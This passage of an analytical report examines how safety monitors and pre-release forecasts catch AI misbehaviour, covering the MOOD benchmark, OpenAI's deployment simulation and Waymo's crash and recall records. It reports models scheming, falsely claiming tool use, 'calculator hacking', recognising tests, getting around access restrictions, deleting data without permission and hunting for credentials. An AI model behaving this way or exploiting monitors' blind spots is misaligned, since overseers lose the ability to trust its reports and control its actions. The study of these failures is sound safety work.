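To check for leakage, the team described the property that defines each group, such as exceedingly flattering language, and had a language model look for it in samples of the training and test data. The model found the property in 93–100% of the test conversations. In the training data, the share was 7.8% for the "controlling" group and at most 4% for every other group. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the model, but their examples show the opposite mistake, where the model missed the property in a test conversation. If the 7.8% were correct, the training set would contain about 6,600 examples of a supposedly novel failure.

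Other researchers use weaker forms of novelty. *ProGuard* (2025) removes half the categories from a list of harms and tests whether models can tell that unsafe content falls outside the remaining categories. Most models struggle to do this. *Shieldstral* (2026) uses test categories that differ from the training categories in name, scope and level of detail, so a classifier cannot succeed by memorising labels, but the harms themselves are similar.

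### Recall on familiar and novel failures

A classifier gives each conversation *x* a score *S*(*x*), and flags it if the score is above a threshold *t*. A classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so Feng and colleagues fix the rate of false alarms. They choose *t* so that, for familiar safe conversations,

P(*S*(*x*) > *t*) = 0.01

There were 2,160 such conversations, so about 22 score above the threshold. Novel conversations do not influence the threshold, which is realistic because a developer could not use failures that nobody has foreseen.

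The table shows recall for classifiers built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The last column shows recall after adding two detectors of unfamiliar text, which the next part explains.

| Unsafe conversations | Number | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 784 | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| False claims about using tools | 1,458 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
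| Hidden use of tools | 1,488 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 1,499 | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven novel kinds | – | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The classifier alone misses 9.2% of familiar failures and, on average, 68.7% of novel ones, a familiar–novel gap of 59.5 points. The novel average depends on which seven kinds of failure the researchers chose, and the miss rates it combines range from 17% to 100%, so it is a poor prediction for any particular failure that nobody has thought of yet. The classifier had the highest recall on the group with the most matches in the leakage check, but it also caught half of the extreme flattery, for which the check found almost no matches.

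Suppose a classifier with these miss rates checks the system in the first section's worked example, which is used 100,000 times and fails 98 times in familiar situations and 100 times in novel ones. If the failures in novel situations are also of kinds the classifier was not trained on, it misses about 9 of the 98 and 69 of the 100, or 78 in total. Applying the miss rate for familiar failures to all 198 would give an estimate of only 18. Novel situations produce about half of all the failures but nearly nine-tenths of the undetected ones.

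### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

Feng and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding detectors that measure how unfamiliar a conversation is, whether or not it looks harmful. One of them uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*T*,

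perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ)

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. With probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40, the perplexity is 20. The team trained a model to predict only the safe conversations in the training set, hoping that anything unlike them would have a high perplexity.

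There were reasons to doubt that this would work well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC articles and used perplexity to separate those articles from CNN and Daily Mail ones. Perplexity scored 0.424 on the ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other detector's measure, Mahalanobis distance, scored 0.944 when applied to the model's internal representation of its summaries.

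Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, taking the cloud's shape into account. If *x* is the point, *μ* the centre and *Σ* the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together, the distance is

√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Suppose that height and arm span have a correlation of 0.9 in some population. A person two standard deviations above average in both is at a distance of 2.1. Another person, two above in height and two below in arm span, is at 8.9. Each measurement is equally unusual for both people, but the second combination is far rarer. In MOOD, the points are activations, the numbers a classifier computes internally as it reads, and the cloud consists of the activations for safe training conversations. (*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses two clouds, one safe and one unsafe, and measures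 the distance to the nearer centre.)

A network's activations reflect only the differences that were useful for its training task. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with a score of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. Feng and colleagues suspect the same effect in MOOD, where some novel conversations produce activations much like those for familiar ones.

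### How much the detectors help

The combined monitor multiplies the detector's score by a weight and adds it to the classifier's score. Feng and colleagues use the largest weight that does not lower recall on familiar failures, so the table's figure for familiar failures could not have fallen. They judge the combined monitor by how many unsafe conversations it catches rather than by how well it detects novelty, as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* recommends.

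They report that average recall rises from 39% to 45%. More exactly, it rises from 38.8% to 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance alone and to 45.7% with both detectors. These averages cover eight groups, one of them familiar. On the seven novel groups alone, average recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2% with both detectors. The gain is uneven, and recall stays below 3% on three groups.

The figure for Mahalanobis distance may be somewhat optimistic. The team tried six ways of extracting the activations, and the five it rejected raised the average by only 0.5 to 1.8 points. The chosen version also did best on familiar failures, but only by 0.2 points. If the team chose it partly for its results on the novel groups, those groups were no longer an independent test.

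Feng and colleagues also report that adding detectors to a small classifier helps more than making the classifier 20 times larger. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with both detectors averaged 36.7%, and a 32-billion-parameter classifier alone averaged 36.0%. The two are effectively tied, but the smaller one uses much less compute, although its perplexity detector requires running a second small model. The result did not hold for Gemma, where the 2-billion-parameter classifier with both detectors averaged 34.8% and the 27-billion-parameter classifier alone averaged 40.4%. The large Gemma classifier may even have scored lower than it could have, since the team used the same training settings for every size.

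The gain also depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. If only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations may trigger a false alarm, both detectors together raise the average from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, they raise it from 44.1% to 50.2%. Doubling the plain classifier's false alarm rate from 1% to 2% therefore gives most of the improvement that the detectors bring at 1%.

### False alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text

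A detector of unfamiliar text will also flag harmless conversations that are unusual. To measure this, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which hardly appears in the training set.

| Monitor | Average recall, all eight groups | False alarms on safe Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
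| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flags nearly everything in Swahili. If 2% of harmless conversations were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 3%, according to the mixture formula. The plain classifier already averages 44.1% recall at a 2% false-alarm rate, so the detector would probably offer no advantage for the same number of false alarms.

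Adding twenty safe Swahili conversations to the data that define the cloud removed most of the problem without lowering average recall. The overall rate in the example would then be about 1.1%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have confirmed that the text is harmless. But developers have to repeat this for each new kind of harmless text, and most kinds are harder to recognise than a language.

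The benchmark contains no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it can't show whether a detector that has learned to treat Swahili as normal still flags harmful Swahili. It also can't show whether the plain classifier's perfect record reflects understanding or a failure to flag anything in that language. *Trust The Typical* (2026), however, reports good results across languages, with far fewer harmless requests blocked, using a filter that works entirely from a model of what safe text looks like.

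### Failures that the base model has already read about

One objection to MOOD is that its failures are not really novel, because the classifiers start from pretrained models whose training data already included plenty of flattery, insecure code and discussion of jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues accept this, but argue that a classifier learns which behaviour counts as unsafe from its later training, so leaving a failure out of that training imitates what happens when a new one appears in a commercial system. They cite the low recall as support, since the classifiers would have caught more of these failures if exposure during pretraining were enough.

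The reply makes a convincing case that the gap exists. The objection still affects how to interpret the numbers, because a failure nobody has written about might be harder to catch than any of these seven. However, commercial classifiers learn from far more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, which could make them better at recognising new ones.

The team tested this second possibility by training classifiers on the restricted set plus six of the seven novel groups, then measuring recall on the seventh. For Gemma 2 9B, recall on the left-out group averaged 51.8%, compared with 31.3% for the original classifier and 39.2% for the version with both detectors. Broader training also gave higher average recall than adding both detectors for the other five base models. Some of the improvement comes from similarity between the groups, because two of them involve tools, and training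 on one helps with the other.

To allow for similarity, Feng and colleagues trained six separate classifiers, each on the restricted set plus one other group, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single classifier trained on all six groups did much better than the six separate ones on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden use of tools (41% against 24%), but about the same or worse on most other kinds of failure. They conclude that variety helps with only some kinds. However, the comparison disadvantages the single classifier, because six classifiers that each raise false alarms on 1% of safe conversations could together raise them on up to 6%, and a higher false-alarm rate makes it easier to catch failures.

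*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also supports combining methods. It tests probes, very small classifiers that read a chatbot's activations, and states for each group of test prompts whether training had included that group. Broad generalisation required both a better probe design and more varied training data. When the probes passed only the uncertain cases, fewer than a tenth of the total, to a full language model, the miss rate was lower than when the language model handled every case.

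## Forecasting chatbot misbehaviour from past conversations

Before releasing a model, OpenAI replays real conversations to estimate how common each failure will be once people use it, which the MOOD benchmark does not measure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tests this method, called deployment simulation, on a series of ChatGPT models. The reference material is OpenAI's log of past conversations. A situation is familiar if users already brought it to the previous model, and novel if they first bring it after the new model comes out.

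### From old conversations to a forecast

The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each message, it deletes the old model's reply and everything after it. The new, unreleased model then writes its own reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list. The team adds any that the audit finds, then finalises the instructions for the graders, which are language models that each check replies for one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast that 12.0 of every 100,000 replies would help with non-violent wrongdoing, and the graders later flagged 11.4.

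The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

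### Random conversations and deliberately difficult prompts

OpenAI also tests new models on prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and publishes the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave an unsafe response to 17.8% of the chosen prompts on harassment, while the simulation, which also uses real conversations, forecast harassment in 0.056% of turns, about 300 times less.

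A higher failure rate helps developers study failures because they find examples quickly. But the rate on chosen prompts applies only to a small group of conversations, and nobody knows what share of real use that group represents. Choosing prompts by their outcome also causes a problem like the forecaster's dilemma. The set contains only situations where earlier models failed, so it can miss a new model's failures in situations that earlier models handled well.

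The two methods can also disagree about which way a rate is moving. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), unsafe sexual responses to chosen prompts fell slightly, from 5.6% for GPT-5.5 to 5.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the simulation forecast a 40% rise, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. For gore, unsafe responses to chosen prompts rose from 20.0% to 29.2%, and the simulation found no significant change. (OpenAI used a lenient test of significance on many categories at once, so one or two of the changes it found may be due to chance.)

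### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared each model with its predecessor to find out which method predicts changes better. Chosen prompts exist for only nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these (92%), and the chosen prompts did so in 7 (54%).

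The difference is based on few cases. Three of the six wrong predictions from the chosen prompts concern extremism, where all the models had perfect scores, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the chosen prompts 7 times. Counting these ties against the chosen prompts is still fair, since a test that every model passes can't be used to predict an increase.

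The condition that the rate changed by at least 1.5 times also matters, because a developer reading a forecast before release can't know which rates will change that much. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* leaves this condition out of its key points. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the chosen prompts 16 times (59%). Excluding extremism, the simulation was right 17 times out of 24 and the chosen prompts 16 times.

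### Forecast rates and the assumption that nothing changes

The simulation also forecasts how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. Williams and colleagues measure the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 is off by a factor of 2 whether the actual rate is 5 or 20. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns.

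| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
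| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rate of false claims about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast a steep fall in this behaviour, but its rate also tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

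They had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a simple assumption, that the new model misbehaves exactly as often as the old one. If *p* is the forecast rate and graders find *K* cases in *N* replies, the score for one category is

−[*K* · log *p* + (*N* − *K*) · log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores lower the more probability it gave to the observed result. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the hypothesis failed (*p* = 0.66). A few categories dominate that average. The simulation's loss on untrue facts cancelled its large gain on false claims about tools, and calculator hacking then made its average worse. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, the median error is about 1.5 for both the simulation and the no-change assumption.

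Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it matters most, in categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Its forecast was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, the no-change assumption is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. The simulation detects real changes, but it also adds its own errors, which make it less accurate than assuming no change where rates have changed little.

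The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The published analysis uses the second set, with some corrections made after the results were known. The simulation outperformed rate estimates based on chosen prompts in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047), but because of those corrections the team does not treat this as a confirmed result. The first set was not significantly better than either alternative.

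OpenAI has since published forecasts for later models, but they have been difficult to check. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the simulation had changed too much to compare GPT-5.5's forecasts fairly with its real rates.

### Changed conversations and imperfect simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model normally works. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Here the conversations are the right ones, so any difference from the real rate comes from the simulation. Let *r*(5.4 → 5.2) be the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's log, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it answers conversations from its own, and *r*(5.4) the real rate. Then

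*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The first bracket measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of imperfect simulation. If the forecast is 10, the replay of the model's own conversations gives 15 and the real rate is 30, changed conversations account for a factor of 1.5 and imperfect simulation for a factor of 2. The two effects can also partly cancel.

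Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in the conversations can therefore explain only a small part of the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT's users get, a mismatch it has since corrected.

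Only the error from changed conversations reflects novelty in what users do. It was probably small partly because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served the same product only a few months apart. It may also have been small because novel conversations were rare. By the mixture formula, if 1% of conversations are novel and the model fails on them ten times as often as on the rest, the overall failure rate rises by only 9%. An error factor of 1.09 would be too small to notice among errors of 1.5, so the small effect of changed conversations is compatible with a large gap between failure rates on familiar and novel conversations.

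The split also depends on the quality of the simulation. If users started asking GPT-5.4 for more web searches, and the simulated browser rarely provoked calculator hacking, both replays would give low rates. The error would then be attributed to the simulation, even though part of it came from changed conversations.

Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. For coding agents, OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side at first picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was then, a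 database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

### New products, new abilities and public conversations

Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work after a sudden change in what a model can do. People who knew that a chatbot couldn't book a flight had little reason to ask, so its log contains few such requests. If a new model can book flights, its developer may not learn how it handles bookings even by replaying every old conversation. A new product has the same problem, and may have no log at all.

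Some evidence about less similar conversations comes from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Their WildChat predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

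Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this test to five models and found that the errors were concentrated in six categories, including calculator hacking and false claims about tools. These categories are closely connected with models acting as agents, which WildChat's mostly short chats hardly cover. Errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the rest, although a few very large misses may account for most of that figure. An evaluator who knew only that errors were small for ordinary chat would have been far too confident in the forecasts for agents.

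Old conversations can reveal new failures. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the model did it about as often on WildChat conversations as in real use, even though those conversations were at least a year old. This was a new kind of failure in familiar situations, and outside researchers could have found it without access to OpenAI's log.

A model's private reasoning helps a grader decide whether a false statement was deliberate, but outsiders usually can't read it. Without the reasoning, the average error for the deception-related categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

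Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The 11 models in both rankings appeared in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.97), so behaviour in ordinary chats may predict behaviour in extreme situations. They also suggest a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults such as invented facts, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about extreme situations. GPT-5.4 may also favour models from its own company, OpenAI, though another OpenAI judge produced almost the same order.

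### Prompts that models recognise as tests

Comparing a model's behaviour on ordinary and unusual prompts is harder when the model can detect which ones come from a tester. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as a test or not. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any discussion of how someone might grade or monitor it.

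| Source of the prompts | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (maths) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

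The first column shows what the model can recognise when asked, and the other two show what it considered without being asked. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

If unusual prompts come from testers and ordinary prompts from users, the difference in failure rates combines the effect of novelty with the effect of being tested. Suppose a model fails on 5% of unusual requests from real users but never fails when it detects a test. If it detects that 60% of the testers' unusual prompts are tests, its measured failure rate on them is 2%, which makes the gap between familiar and novel prompts look much too small. Testing can also make the gap look too large, because a model may handle files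 less carefully when its environment appears artificial than when the files belong to a real user.

Also taking the unusual prompts from the log would remove much, but perhaps not all, of this difference. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply explains that models tend to mention tests when something unexpected happens, such as a tool returning an error or a file changing since the model last read it. Such events also occur in real use, so if they make a model suspect a test, novelty and suspicion are partly linked even in real conversations.

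Newer models may also be better at recognising simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Those conversations came from a mix of models, so it is unclear how much of Astra's higher rate is due to the simulation and how much to Astra itself.

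In the same simulation, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, so stated suspicion of being tested doesn't explain Astra's better result. This check can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down, and according to the card, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

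Astra also behaves better than Sol in the same card's deliberately difficult tests, but the rates are very different. When a warning or access restriction blocked a task, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The simulation flagged serious misbehaviour in only 0.135% of Sol's tasks and 0.063% of Astra's. Astra did behave worse in one way in the simulation, searching for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

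### Missing conversations and rare failures

The ChatGPT study leaves out conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, and use by businesses and programmers through ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex or OpenAI's API. It also excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, but they may disproportionately remove unusual conversations, for example if people choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects. The forecasts are therefore most reliable for the kinds of conversation the study includes.

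The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model or where the conversation would go next. Simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. The error from changed conversations was at most a factor of about 2.5, and this already includes the effect of GPT-5.4's earlier replies and users' reactions to them, since its own log contains both.

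Checking a forecast after release can't reveal misbehaviour that the graders fail to recognise, because the same graders produce both the predicted and observed rates. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is meant to catch some of it, but the evidence for its sensitivity is that it would have found one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, before GPT-5.1's release. OpenAI tested a related monitor for coding agents by removing the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from its instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of serious cases at least the second-highest severity level seen in real use, but it gave fewer than half of them the "serious" rating, the level at which people usually review cases.

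The method cannot yet forecast very rare failures. OpenAI reports a limit of about one in 200,000 messages in its experiments. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. If it doesn't appear, the 3/*N* rule still allows a rate of up to three per million, 30 times the true one.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for their true frequency. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, and that the model fails on one in 10,000 of those, or one in ten million conversations overall. A random sample of a million would contain about 1,000 conversations of that kind and probably no failures. If the developer instead collected 100,000 of them from a larger log, it could expect about ten failures. It could publish the failure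 rate for that kind of conversation separately, and multiply it by 1/1,000 to get the contribution to the overall rate. But the developer has to know which conversations to collect, and the log has to contain them, which it won't if the failure depends on something only the new model can do.

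## Driverless taxis in ordinary traffic and in unusual situations

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs taxis without drivers in several American cities and publishes their mileage and crashes. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 the taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer crashes than people would have had over the same distance. But since 2025 the cars have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. The reference material here is the cars' past driverless service, so a situation is familiar if the cars have encountered its kind many times in that service, rare if only a few times, and novel if never. Outsiders can't see Waymo's logs, so they have to judge how familiar a situation is from public reports.

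### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

The table shows vehicles in crashes with a reported injury, per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
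| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death is 95% below the benchmark. It had about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. They also raise the injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of crashes that drivers don't report to the police. If they do this by dividing by 0.68, the overall benchmark without the correction would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

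The comparison also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so the benchmark counts crashed vehicles to make the comparison fair.

The cities differ mainly in how often human drivers crash. The human benchmark varies more than threefold between them, while Waymo's crash rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86. Atlanta's figure is based on only about seven crashes.

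Waymo also sorts crashes by type. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 predicted from the benchmark. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted. The advantage is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

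None of these groups separates familiar from novel situations. The crash types describe how vehicles collided, so a collision at an intersection where the traffic lights had failed would go into the same row as any other collision at an intersection. Calculating a crash rate for failed lights would require marking those crashes and also knowing how many miles the cars drove, or how many intersections they crossed, while the traffic lights were out.

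### The insurance institute's comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's record with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed from Waymo's record the crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes people leave unreported. Companies had to tell the federal regulator about very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, and 64 of those crashes involved Waymo cars without a driver.

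| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin's apparently exceptional crash rate is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from an eighth to almost four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, and its own figures show no sign that Austin is unusual.

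The size of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depends on the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and concentrates on the streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars have a lower rate in both comparisons, by 90% in one and 76% in the other.

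The study also found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that the cars are worse at driving in the dark, or only that they do more of it. Nobody publishes the miles either group drives in the dark, so the study could not calculate a crash rate for those conditions. Other robotaxi companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate any crash rate, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

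### School buses, floodwater, closed lanes and hand signals

Drivers have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains why some of its cars did not stay stopped. Waymo's software includes features that keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

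This explanation probably covers only some of the cases. The changed software reached most cars in mid-September, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six incidents in Atlanta since May. Incidents also continued after the fix, including one on 1 December in which the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to the Austin school district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

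Stopped school buses are an ordinary sight on weekday mornings, so Waymo's cars mishandled a familiar situation when they illegally passed them in Austin. These violations would not appear in a crash rate because nobody was hit. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the school district had not heard about the violations from its bus drivers. It found them by reviewing video from bus cameras after an incident in Atlanta.

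On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, but the filing lists only this event, so the situation was probably rare. The sensors had detected the hazard and the software responded wrongly, so a better detector of unfamiliar situations would not have helped. TTNews, a transport news site, reports that nobody was injured, so the event would not count as an injury crash.

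In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

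The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none of them involving a collision. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and then recalled all 4,488 cars. Construction zones may have been novel when driverless freeway service began, but they weren't by October, after 13 earlier incidents and a recall. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so even a freeway collision couldn't be properly compared with human driving.

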